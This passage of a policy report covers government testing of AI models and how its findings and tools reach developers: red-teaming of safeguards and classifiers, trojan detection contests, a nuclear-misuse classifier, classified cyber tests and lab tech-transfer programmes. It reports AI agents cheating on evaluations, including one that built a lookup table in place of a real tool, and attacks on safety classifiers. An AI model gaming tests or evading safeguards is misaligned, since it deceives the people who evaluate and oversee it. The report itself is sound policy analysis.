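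The software industry seemed comfortable with these terms. A senior vice-president of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told Nextgov/FCW that the centre was the right place in government for this work, and stressed that companies took part voluntarily (*Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*). The same week, news came out that the White House was considering an executive order to set up government testing of models before release. Companies may have preferred agreements they could negotiate themselves.

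### What developers changed

The best accounts of what developers do with the findings date from 12 September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described a year or so of work with the American and British institutes. They report several specific changes:

- The American centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use a computer on someone's behalf. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).
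- UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on its safeguards against biological misuse. In response, OpenAI made engineering fixes to its products, corrected problems in how it enforced its policies, and gave some of its classifiers (programs that screen conversations for misuse) extra training.
- Both institutes tested Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company patched several weaknesses and improved its detection systems. After one finding, it restructured its safeguards to deal with a whole class of weaknesses.

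UK AISI, for example, began working with OpenAI in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI tested prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI tested them again. The two teams met roughly once a week. OpenAI gave the testers internal policy documents, models without certain guardrails, and information that a real attacker wouldn't have. According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the full system had become substantially stronger.

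Anthropic also found that deeper access and longer collaboration produced better findings. It told testers how its safeguards worked and which weaknesses it already knew about, so they didn't waste time rediscovering them. At critical points the teams were in touch every day. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also describes in-depth access as necessary for the work. Such close collaboration makes testing agreements demanding for both sides, and probably hard to extend to dozens of small developers.

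OpenAI and Anthropic both had an interest in presenting the work as a success. They chose which examples to publish, and neither says how many problems it left unfixed. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) also credits the testing with improvements, but it relies on the companies' posts for the details, so it adds little independent confirmation. Still, the changes are specific, and some would have taken real engineering work. OpenAI had put its biological safeguards through more than 5,000 hours of other testing, yet UK AISI still sent more than a dozen reports, which suggests government testers can find problems that others miss.

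These findings partly reached the fourth level of the adoption scale set out at the start of this report, where a result can change a model or its release. Anthropic gave the institutes its safeguards to test before it launched Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and OpenAI strengthened its biological safeguards in the months around two launches. Although the centre had early access to ChatGPT Agent, the flaws in it seem to have been found only after OpenAI released it. Neither company describes delaying or cancelling a launch because of a government test.

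These were also findings rather than tools. For example, government testers built an automated system for improving attacks on Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards using an attack the system had produced, but doesn't say that it received the system. If it didn't, it would need the government testers or a similar system of its own to repeat the test on its next model.

Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, went further. Together they built a classifier to guard against nuclear misuse. Anthropic deployed it on conversations with Claude, where early data suggested that it worked well. This is one of the clearest cases of a developer routinely using a safety tool from a government partnership, and Anthropic had helped build the tool for its own product.

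Spreading such a tool to other companies may be harder. Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the nuclear agency. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* also mentions working through the Forum on shared evaluation methods. Each company would still have to adapt the classifier to its own models and traffic, and competitors might hesitate to explain exactly where their safeguards had failed.

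### Voluntary access

A developer can also decline to take part. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, even though the company had praised their earlier collaboration. British testers were due to get the model later.

Governments can also interfere with access. UK AISI depended on the cooperation of American companies, but the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the *Telegraph*, reports that the administration dropped this request in October 2026.

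In the United States, developers also have to consider who will see the results. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the NIST centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. A company might be less willing to hand over a model with its safeguards removed if it suspected that political staff would use the findings against it or to help a competitor. Outsiders can't easily judge how likely that is. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not yet published it.

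Losing early access would matter more for some tests than for others. A government can run DualChem on a model after its release and learn much the same about its chemistry capabilities. The work on safeguards depended on prototypes, internal documents, and a company willing to fix what the testers found. If testers get the model only after launch, the company can still fix a flaw, but customers will already have been using the product.

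## Tools that cannot be fully published

After testing a developer's model, a government often shares the findings but not the test itself. Governments hold tools back for three main reasons: developers could train their models on the test, the tool could help an attacker, or it could contain classified knowledge.

### Test contamination

If a test's questions get into a model's training data, the model may remember the answers instead of working them out. Researchers call this contamination. It often happens by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where people post and discuss test questions.

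Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model can answer half of all questions like them without having memorised the answers. If it has memorised the answers to 20 of the 100, it gets those 20 right, plus half of the other 80, which is 40 more. Its score is 60%, ten percentage points above its real ability.

Weaker models gain more from contamination. After memorising the same 20 questions, a model with a true score of 20% would score 36%, while one with a true score of 90% would rise only to 92%. Contamination can also reverse a ranking. The model in the example would beat an uncontaminated rival with a true score of 55%.

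A tester can estimate how many questions a model has memorised by writing new ones of the same kind and difficulty. If the model scores 60% on the old questions and 50% on the new ones, it has probably memorised about 20% of the old ones. But good questions are expensive to write (the 600 in DualChem needed trained chemists), and the new ones stop being useful once they leak.

Memorised answers make a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of hacking skill, but contamination makes it look safer than it is on a test of refusals. A developer could train a model to refuse the exact requests in the test, and the model might still answer slightly different ones. Making a model look too safe is the more worrying error, because it could lead a company to release a model it should have held back.

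### Attack tools and secrets

Contamination is a reason to keep test questions private, but not the software that runs them. Inspect, for example, is public, and anyone can use it with private questions.

The risk in publishing an attack tool comes from the software itself, because anyone can run it to find ways past a model's safeguards. This risk can fade once developers have fixed the weaknesses the tool finds. But they can't fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so the tool may remain dangerous for a long time.

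Classified knowledge is the hardest to share. A good question about nuclear weapons can reveal which details matter, even without the answer. However much officials trust a company, they can't show such a question to its engineers unless the engineers have security clearances.

Governments can still give developers something short of full publication:

| Alternative | What a developer receives | What stays hidden |
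|---|---|---|
| Government runs the test | A score, and sometimes an explanation | The questions and answers |
| Public method with private questions | The instructions, practice examples and a score | The questions that count, at least for a while |
| Access for vetted users | The tool, or a way to use it on somebody else's computers | Nothing from vetted users, but everyone else is shut out |
| A filter built from secret knowledge | A working filter, or the means to build one | The knowledge behind it |

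### NIST's blind tests

NIST took the approach in the first row with its AI Technology Evaluation, or AITE. According to the road map NIST (2026) published on 24 July, outsiders can take part in two ways. A data provider gives NIST a dataset that nobody else can get and a task to perform on it, and learns how well leading models perform it. A model provider submits a model and receives its scores, which it can compare with other models' scores on the same data.

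A hospital could use this to find out which model reads its scans best before buying one. But the scans might not stay private if NIST sent them to a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer could record them.

AITE is still very small. It began with one model's results on three image-analysis tests, which NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists as quantum science, genomics and public safety. None of these tests measures whether a model is dangerous or how well its safeguards work. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests, but in the first phase it will accept only "a very limited number" of new tests and models.

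NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect submitted models and data as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive but unclassified material. A classified test would need a different system. NIST also warns that results on only a few tasks may not carry over to new ones.

The scores are public, and NIST identifies each model by name. This helps customers but makes AITE awkward for a developer to use for testing an unfinished model. The road map provides for scores and measures of uncertainty, but not a list of the questions a model got wrong, so a developer with a poor result may have to work out the cause alone.

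### TrojAI and temporary secrecy

IARPA, the research agency for American intelligence, used the approach in the second row for its TrojAI programme, which began in 2019. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model, which works normally until it meets a particular trigger. In an example from SIGNAL Media, a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians could have a trojan that makes it classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. IARPA wanted software that was easy to integrate and could find trojans before a model was deployed.

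NIST ran the tests as a series of contests. For each round it trained a collection of models, some with trojans, and gave research teams a set to practise on. The teams wrote detectors and sent them to NIST, which ran them against hidden models on offline computers. A public leaderboard showed the scores.

The scores from a hidden test can still reveal information about it. A team that submits 50 versions of a detector and keeps the best one has learned something about the hidden models without seeing them. NIST therefore kept a separate holdout set of models that the leaderboard didn't use. *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) reported that several teams also met the target on this set, so the teams as a group had not tuned their detectors too closely to the leaderboard.

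NIST then prepared to publish both the test models and the holdout models from that round. Its public catalogue also lists the holdout data from round 10 of its *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*. A company that missed the contest could use this material to check its own detector. Each new round needs new data, however. Training more models with trojans mostly takes computing power, but a chemistry test run this way would need a new set of expert questions every time.

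Taking part was also more work than downloading a test. Each team's research software had to run unattended on someone else's computer, and when it crashed, the team had to fix it, resubmit it and wait. NIST kept the models hidden because teams might otherwise have inspected them by hand, and the aim was to build an automatic detector.

TrojAI clearly influenced research. Its manager, Kristopher Reese, told SIGNAL Media that its teams had produced just over 150 publications. But publications don't show that any company screens models with a TrojAI detector before deploying them, which was the programme's purpose. Outside researchers were also less involved than its organisers had hoped.

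### Vetted users and rebuilt tools

A laboratory can also give the whole tool to people it trusts. The most detailed proposals for this come from biology, where AI tools that design useful proteins might also help someone design a dangerous pathogen. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes sorting tools into tiers by risk, setting criteria for legitimate users, and verifying their identities. It argues that managing access this way also makes it easier to oversee what users do with the tools.

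Vetted users might get a copy of the tool, or they might only send requests to it while it stays on its owner's computers. The second arrangement is safer because the owner can watch for misuse and cut off access. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) says that the safety of biological tools depends mostly on these outside controls, because the models can't assess a user's intent or refuse a request.

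A government could offer a red-teaming program to the safety teams of known developers on similar terms. But if the government hosted the program, the developers would have to let government computers attack an unreleased model, which would be awkward for them. If the teams got copies instead, one careless user could leak the program to everyone.

Controlled access also assumes that outsiders can't easily build the tool themselves. UK AISI and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tested this assumption in *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), released on 26 October. They asked AI coding agents to rebuild three biological tools. Each agent got either the abstract or the full text of the tool's scientific paper, plus training data and 12 hours on one modest graphics processor, but no internet access.

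The table shows how well the rebuilt tools performed when the agents had the full paper. A score of 100% means a rebuilt tool matched the original on the one measure tested.

| Tool | Original code public? | Average score, from weakest to strongest agent | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular design tool (unnamed) | No | 99% to 101% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN, which designs a protein sequence to fit a given shape | Yes | 77% to 110% | $19.22 |
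| RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures | Yes | 0% to 23%, leaving out one agent that cheated | $31.24 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent left out of the last row, averaged almost 100%, but it had built a lookup table of known proteins instead of a tool that generates new ones. Claude Opus 5's best attempts at RFdiffusion3 reached about 60%, but the proteins these generated almost entirely lacked a common structure that nearly all of the original tool's proteins contained. Muthupandiyan and colleagues did not count any attempt at this tool as a clear success. But the original RFdiffusion3 training code scored zero when they ran it for the same 12 hours, so the agents may have needed more computing power.

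Claude Opus 5 matched the original ProteinMPNN from the abstract alone, but this may not show that a short description is enough to reproduce a tool. ProteinMPNN's code has been public for years, and the agents may have seen it in training. An AI judge found signs that agents were recalling details from training in 17 of 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN, compared with three of 24 at the unnamed tool.

The unnamed tool is therefore the better guide to whether keeping code private works. All four agents matched it for less than the price of a textbook. The test was fairly easy, though, because it measured only whether the tool's molecules were chemically valid and didn't consider whether they would be useful as drugs.

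The agents also had the training data. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding code doesn't guarantee control over what a tool can do, and that controlling data deserves more attention. Another UK AISI study from the same day found it effective to remove dangerous data before training a protein model that anyone can download, but users might be able to undo this with further training.

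For safety tools, this suggests that a government gains little by hiding ordinary code while publishing a detailed account of how it works. An attacker could have an agent rebuild the code, while honest developers would have to do the same or go without. Private test questions are harder to recover. An agent given a description of a chemistry test could write a similar one, but it couldn't reproduce the exact 600 questions. Classified knowledge may be harder still to rebuild, if the description doesn't reveal it. The study covered only three tools, none of them a safety test, so it supports this conclusion only indirectly.

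### A filter for nuclear conversations

Anthropic's nuclear classifier is an example of the last approach in the earlier table. The company announced it on 21 August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The classifier scans conversations with Claude and separates possible work on weapons from ordinary talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

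Staff from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of warning signs whose classification level allowed them to share it with Anthropic, and Anthropic turned the list into the classifier. This let Anthropic use some of the NNSA's knowledge about weapons without seeing the secrets behind it.

The NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' conversations, so they agreed to test the classifier on made-up conversations. Anthropic generated test prompts from examples that the NNSA supplied, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Some were concerning and others were harmless. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, and the NNSA checked that the scores agreed with the intended labels. Anthropic then made improvements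 and repeated the process.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning. If the test used 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would flag none in a sample of 80 almost half the time.

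Real conversations are very different, because few people who ask about nuclear topics want a weapon. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 nuclear conversations are concerning, and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch about 95 of the concerning ones and also flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so more than 90% of its warnings would be false.

Anthropic found that the classifier raised false alarms in real use. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. Another system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. At the time of the announcement, it was experimental and monitored only part of Claude's traffic. Anthropic gave no error rates for real conversations.

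Anthropic also doesn't say whether its published rates come from new prompts or from prompts it had already used to improve the classifier. If it reused prompts, the rates could be too high, for the same reason NIST needed a separate holdout set in TrojAI.

No other developer appears to have announced a similar classifier since Anthropic offered to share its approach. Some may have built one without announcing it, because a company has little reason to tell attackers what it monitors. A developer that accepted the offer could measure how well its version worked, but it would have to trust the NNSA to have left no important gaps in the list.

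### Secret tests of hacking ability

The American government's newest cyber tests are more secret than any of these. President Trump ordered them on 2 June 2026. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

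The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. Under the order, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order rules out using these provisions to require a licence for new models.

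The White House finished the framework on time but didn't publish it. An official confirmed on 3 August that it was finished, gave no details, and said that industry partners would meet at the White House the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself isn't, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) notes that the White House also didn't say when companies would begin using it. The White House still hadn't released the framework by 10 September, when CBS News reported on it again.

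Under the order, a developer learns whether its model is covered, and the government shares its assessments "as appropriate". If the NSA told a company its model was unusually good at hacking, the company might delay the release or add safeguards without ever seeing the test. As with the NIST centre's classified tests, though, the company couldn't run the test itself, even during training, when the model is easiest to change.

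### The NIST centre's reports

A week after the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told NIST's AI testing centre to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, as Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* pointed out.

The centre did publish some assessments afterwards. NIST lists reports on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, and a joint report with UK AISI on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It also lists new guidance on handling incidents, but no assessment of an American model from after the reported pause. The newest model on the list came out in August, which fits the Associated Press's statement in November that the centre had stopped publishing such reports.

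The reports on Chinese models may also have become narrower. In a letter to the Commerce Department on 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) cited reporting that the centre had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in those models, even though the administration's AI plan called for that work. He asked why officials had blocked reports.

Even a short public report can help a company that is choosing a model. The joint assessment found that Kimi K3 was less capable at hacking than the leading American models, but that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. A bank could use both findings without seeing the test questions.

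### How much secrecy is justified?

Security is a good reason to withhold parts of a hacking test. A realistic test needs computer systems with real weaknesses, and its answers are working attacks. If some of those weaknesses are still unfixed elsewhere, publishing the test would show criminals how to exploit them. A detailed report could also show criminals which model would help them most. If developers knew the exact threshold, they could train a model to score just below it.

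The argument against withholding a test is that developers can't adopt it or check it for mistakes if they can't see it. Mistakes are common, and AISI said in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its own cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats can solve a task without the skill the task is meant to measure. Testers can catch this by reading what the model did, but a developer that receives only a classified verdict has no way to do that.

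Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, accepted part of the security case in a letter to two White House officials on 26 June, praising the NSA's expertise and acknowledging the risk that adversaries could steal technology (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). But he asked the administration to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible", because open findings help researchers and companies build better tests. He cited the centre's work on the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example, because that work warned American businesses about security weaknesses in models they might have used.

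An agency can publish a test's results without publishing the test. UK AISI has reported on the hacking abilities of American models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. An American agency could similarly describe what kinds of skill its classified tests cover and how often the scoring is wrong. Developers could also ask to have a few employees with security clearances examine a test. The outside auditors that AI companies have agreed to hire might do this for several companies at once.

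The security case for withholding the framework is much weaker, since it isn't classified. Developers that haven't seen the framework can't easily judge what they would have to hand over, who would see their models, or how the government would protect those models. The White House could explain this without revealing any of the tests.

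## Funding the step from prototype to product

Many tools from government laboratories are unfinished, though most aren't secret. Oak Ridge's research programme, for example, paid for a working version of Lantern, its red-teaming tool. A bank or an AI developer that wanted to run Lantern every week would also need technical support and evidence that the tool works on models like its own.

### What research grants leave unpaid

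Nadia Carlsten, who managed a federal programme meant to fill this gap, explained the problem in GovernmentCIO Magazine's *Pulling Cybersecurity Tech Out of Valley of Death*. Research grants usually cover research and nothing else, so scientists can't spend them on building a prototype, meeting investors or travelling to see a possible partner. For an automated red-teaming program, the unpaid work would include:

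- Hardening. Engineers have to make the program run on other people's computers, with models its authors never tried.
- Documentation and training. New users need to know what the settings do and what a bad score means.
- Pilots. A company tries the program on its own systems, and somebody from the laboratory probably has to help.
- Finding customers. Someone has to work out who needs the program and what they would pay.
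- Support. Developers keep releasing new models, and the program has to keep working with them.

In *Building a Bridge across the Transition Chasm*, D'Amico, O'Brien and Larkin (2013) described how their company, Secure Decisions, took three cybersecurity tools from first idea to operational use, mostly on government money that stopped and started. They found that each stage needed different people, and that a scientist who could prove a concept often wasn't the right person to lead the engineering. For their third tool, MeerCAT, which helps analysts find risks in wireless networks, they added a part-time product manager and gave her some of the credit for its success. Government users downloaded the suite that includes MeerCAT more than 9,000 times.

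Many of the company's problems were mundane. SecureScope, its first tool, showed security events in 3D colour, and the team had not expected users to need to print screenshots in black and white. The team called a very early version of its second tool, VIAssist, a "prototype", so potential partners assumed it was ready for operational testing. By the time a real prototype existed two years later, some of those partners had lost interest.

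Certification did more damage. SecureScope took seven years to reach real operations. Then the sites using it suddenly required a security certificate that hadn't existed when the work began, which cut its use short. Such an evaluation often cost $200,000 or more, and the developers had usually written a newer version by the time it finished. Those rules applied to government networks, and an AI developer can set its own. But a bank or hospital will probably have an approval process that the research grant didn't budget for.

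### The Homeland Security model

Maughan, Balenson and colleagues (2013), in *Crossing the “Valley of Death”*, proposed planning for all this before the research starts. The Science and Technology Directorate of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used their model for its cybersecurity research. It has five main steps:

1. Officials ask the people who would use new tools, such as operators of critical infrastructure, what they need most.
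2. The officials turn those needs into research problems and invite proposals. Each proposal has to say how mature the technology is, what it would cost to finish, and how it would reach users.
3. During the research, users watch demonstrations and comment on them. The researchers get access to a shared test network and realistic data, along with training in how to explain a product's value to a customer.
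4. Testers, sometimes including red teams, look for weaknesses in the result.
5. Users try the tool in a pilot, and the researchers present it to investors and companies.

The cycle then starts again with new requirements. The funding a tool needs depends on how mature it is. A mature tool may need only a short demonstration, while a new idea also needs money for applied research and development. Maughan and colleagues advise agencies not to insist on one route, such as open source, because different routes suit different tools and customers.

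The most detailed example is IronKey, a secure USB drive. DHS paid for development and an independent test, ran a pilot among its own staff, and then bought the drives as standard equipment for the directorate. The company also raised more than $20 million in venture capital and grew from two founders to over 100 employees. Imation bought it in 2011. DHS was useful as an early customer as well as a funder, but private investors took on a large part of the cost.

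Maughan directed the DHS division that ran this research. His three coauthors worked at SRI International, a research institute that DHS paid for the work, and SRI also taught the training course that the article credits with helping IronKey. So all four had reasons to think well of the model. They list 13 successes but don't say how many projects failed, so readers can't work out a success rate.

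The successes also vary a lot. Microsoft bought one of the companies, while the evidence for another is "over 100 pilot deployments". A third is a Secure Decisions tool for analysing network traffic, which had a pilot at US-CERT, the government's cyber emergency team. In the same issue of the magazine, D'Amico and colleagues reported that VIAssist, apparently the same tool, was installed at US-CERT but not yet approved to operate.

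### Transition to Practice

DHS set up a separate programme, Transition to Practice, for tools that other agencies had already paid to develop. It began in 2012 with White House backing, according to the DHS Science and Technology Directorate's *Transition to Practice* page. Carlsten's team visited federal laboratories and universities, listened to pitches and chose about eight technologies a year. Every tool had to be at least a proof of concept. The team also considered what its pilot partners needed and whether investors would still be interested two or three years later.

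Each tool stayed in the programme for three years. The first two were active, and the third was for tools that needed more time. DHS reserved the programme's money for transition work, which gave researchers a reason to do it. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia cyber-testing contributes to DHS Transition to Practice* describes how staff there tested other laboratories' tools to see whether they were ready for a pilot or for sale.

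The programme also held four or five demonstration days a year, each for a different audience, such as banks in New York or investors in Silicon Valley. Speakers gave short, fairly untechnical pitches, and engineers could ask harder questions in the afternoon. Carlsten thought such events were necessary because companies had no easy way to find out that the tools existed.

Interested organisations could then pilot a tool without taking a commercial licence. The pilots carried little risk for them and gave the researchers feedback. Some companies skipped the pilot and licensed a tool directly. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory offered something in between, a two-page licence that let a company examine a technology for six months for $1,000 (FCW's *National Lab offers tech test drives to business* (2017)).

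Letting companies pilot a tool without licensing it is probably the part most worth copying for AI. A developer could run a laboratory's red-teaming tool inside its own network, on an unreleased model, and tell the laboratory what went wrong. The laboratory would learn whether anyone wanted the tool before paying to finish it. The three-year schedule is a worse fit for red-teaming tools, which can become outdated within months.

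### What the counts measure

The number of licences the programme reported rose quickly. By early 2015 it had 24 technologies and two licences (HSToday's *New Malware Cybersecurity Technology Licensed by DHS S&T*). In July 2017, Bauer (2017) described FLOWER, a network analysis tool, as the tenth technology that a company had licensed. FCW put the number at 19 that December, and Crews (2018), in *DOE-Backed National Labs License 19 Cybersecurity Tools to Private Sector*, repeated it in March 2018. That May, DHS announced its 20th "transition", bringing the total to what Carlsten said was half of the portfolio (Intelligence Community News' *DHS S&T transitions 20th cybersecurity technology through TTP*).

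These figures don't all count the same thing. Nicholas (2022), in *DHS Transitioned 10 Cyber Tech Concepts to Marketplace in FY2017*, lists the ten tools that DHS claimed for fiscal 2017:

| Tool | Developed at | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit detection tool | University of North Carolina | Start-up, ZeroPoint Dynamics |
| REnigma, which records what malware does | Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory | Start-up, Deterministic Security |
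| A system for protecting network connections | Worcester Polytechnic Institute | Start-up, ContexSure Networks |
| Hyperion, which detects malware | Oak Ridge | Licence to Lenvio |
| FLOWER | Pacific Northwest | Licence to zSofTech Solutions |
| MLSTONES, Digital Ants and SerialTap | Pacific Northwest | Licences to IP Group |
| PcapDB, which captures network traffic for searching | Los Alamos | Open-source release |
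| Keylime, a security tool for cloud computing | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Open-source release |

A "transition" could be a licence, a new company or an open-source release. The number of "licensed" tools rose from ten to 19 in five months, which would require nine new licences if the label were accurate. But in a November 2017 press release, DHS counted only six transitions of any kind in the previous six months. The 19 tools probably included start-ups and open-source releases as well.

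Hyperion also appears in the fiscal 2017 list even though DHS had announced it in 2015 as the programme's second success. The new announcement was for a different licence on the same software. It isn't clear whether DHS counted Hyperion twice in its running total.

Getting half the portfolio out of the laboratory still looks good, especially since some of the tools were fairly new to the programme. But Carlsten's team chose tools it expected to sell, so some might have found a licensee without the programme's help. Nobody seems to have compared them with similar tools the team turned down. None of these announcements gives the number of organisations that ran pilots, or the number still using a tool a year later.

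### After the licence

Hyperion examines a program's code to work out what it would do, without running it. According to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Honors Gallery*, Oak Ridge National Laboratory spent four years developing it, and funding from several sources made the rights harder to sort out before anyone could license it. DHS selected it in 2012. SIGNAL Media reported that R&K Cyber Solutions, a small company in Virginia, took a non-exclusive licence in 2015. R&K later spun off a company called Lenvio to develop the business. Lenvio took an exclusive licence in 2017, according to CyberScoop and Oak Ridge's *Lenvio Inc. exclusively licenses ORNL malware behavior detection technology*.

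That was five years after DHS chose the tool. Lenvio took a second, stronger licence, which suggests that the company saw a market for Hyperion. But neither DHS nor Oak Ridge appears to have published customer figures, so it's hard to tell whether many organisations used it.

The three Pacific Northwest tools have a longer public record. MLSTONES finds pieces of malicious code using methods for comparing protein sequences, and Digital Ants sends out sensors that move around a network and gather wherever one of them finds trouble (Nextgov's *DHS Commercializes Two Nature-Themed Cyber Products*). SerialTap is a physical device that monitors old industrial equipment, such as dam controls.

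Richard Robinson, an entrepreneur with a technical team, and Scott Forbes of IP Group, which had money to invest, both found these tools through the DHS programme and separately took trial licences. According to the Federal Laboratory Consortium, the laboratory introduced them to each other. IP Group then set up a company, Cynash, with Robinson in charge and an exclusive licence for all three tools. The trial licences and the introduction cost very little, and they probably helped the tools more than another research grant would have.

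Cynash's initial offering was SerialTap (Informed Infrastructure's *Cynash Expands to Northern Ireland With New Office and Subsidiary*). In July 2019 the company was ready to ship an analysis system that used SerialTap sensors, according to Informed Infrastructure's *Cynash Announces Commercial Availability of New Cynalytic™ Analytics Platform* (2019). Robinson later appears as chief executive of Cynalytica (NDIA's *Richard Robinson*), which seems to be the same business under a new name. Help Net Security reported that Cynalytica had delivered its first SerialGuard, a similar product, to an American gas pipeline operator. The company was still active in 2025, when it announced a partnership with PwC Middle East (Channel Post MEA's *PwC Middle East, Cynalytica To Strengthen Industrial Cybersecurity* (2025)).

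MLSTONES seems to have stayed closer to the laboratory. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2019) was still publicising it almost two years after Cynash took the licence. A seminar notice from CySER (2022), a cybersecurity education institute, named a Pacific Northwest researcher as the project's current principal investigator. There is no clear public sign that Cynash or Cynalytica sold a product based on MLSTONES or Digital Ants, although either could be part of other software.

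DHS counted three transitions here, but only SerialTap visibly led to a product. A licence count therefore can't show lasting use, even when every licence is genuine. It would be more useful to ask each licensee, two years later, how many organisations were running the tool. The answers would help officials choose the next eight tools.

### What replaced the programme

The 2019 cohort was open to any technology that affected national security, including chemical detectors and screening equipment, according to GovCIO Media's *DHS ‘Transition to Practice’ Program Expands from Cybersecurity*. Carlsten said the programme's success had led to the change. The broader scope also meant that security software had to compete with other technologies DHS might want.

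By March 2021 the directorate was running a Commercialization Accelerator Program, which Rein (2021) presented to potential partners in *Commercialization Accelerator Program*. It offered much the same help as Transition to Practice, including market research, prototype development, training and demonstrations. Before agreeing to a project, officials assessed the technology's market, competitors and legal rights, and estimated what the remaining work would cost. DHS does not appear to have announced when Transition to Practice ended or whether the accelerator formally replaced it.

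The accelerator's grants were small. In 2022 it offered up to $225,000 per project (Federal Laboratory Consortium, *DHS S&T Program Offers $225K and Support to Move Tech*, 2022). After its first call for proposals, it awarded seven federal laboratories a total of $1.1 million, an average of about $157,000 each (AFCEA, *Department of Homeland Security Awards $1.1M for Research*). That average is less than the price D'Amico and colleagues gave for a single security certificate.

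Executive Gov reported that one of the seven awards went to NIST for its Artificial Intelligence Bug Finder. These awards are especially useful to NIST because it can't easily attract a company by offering exclusive rights to code its employees wrote.

In April 2025 DHS cancelled the directorate's university research centres and other grants (Washington Technology, *DHS cancels S&T grants under a new mission focus for the directorate*, 2025). The accelerator's first awards had gone to federal laboratories, so it may have escaped these cuts.

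### The Energy Department's grants

The Energy Department has more money for this kind of work, though it reserves its main fund for energy. For its 2021 audit, GAO interviewed officials and researchers at seven laboratories and sites, as well as companies and universities. It grouped the barriers to technology transfer into gaps in funding, legal and administrative problems, and research that didn't match what industry needed.

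A researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory ran into the last of these after developing a solar cell that converted sunlight very efficiently. Companies told the laboratory they were more interested in panels that lasted longer. A laboratory could make the same mistake by perfecting an attack that AI developers already know how to stop.

The department runs a two-month course, Energy I-Corps, in which researchers interview possible customers with help from an industry mentor. Participants told GAO that it helped them a lot. But only 275 of the laboratories' more than 20,000 scientists and engineers had taken it since 2015, and the department hadn't worked out how many others needed it.

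One legal problem was a clause that required partners to protect the government and the laboratory's contractor from liability for resulting products. Officials said disputes over such terms rarely stopped a deal but often delayed it. The department responded with a library of pre-approved clauses that laboratories could offer instead of drafting new ones.

The Department of Energy's Technology Commercialization Fund addresses the funding gap by giving department researchers between $100,000 and $1.5 million for projects lasting six months to three years. It awarded $24.3 million to 77 projects in fiscal 2019 and $33.6 million to 82 in fiscal 2020, so the average award rose from about $316,000 to about $410,000. Applicants needed a signed agreement with an outside partner to receive $250,000 or more.

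Through 2020, the partner also had to match the grant, in cash or in kind. A company that puts up $400,000 probably wants the technology, so the rule was a fairly good test of demand. But laboratories had trouble finding partners, and Congress replaced the rule with a different cost-sharing requirement in December 2020. A matching rule would be a bad way to choose safety tests, because companies may pay little for tests that mostly benefit the public.

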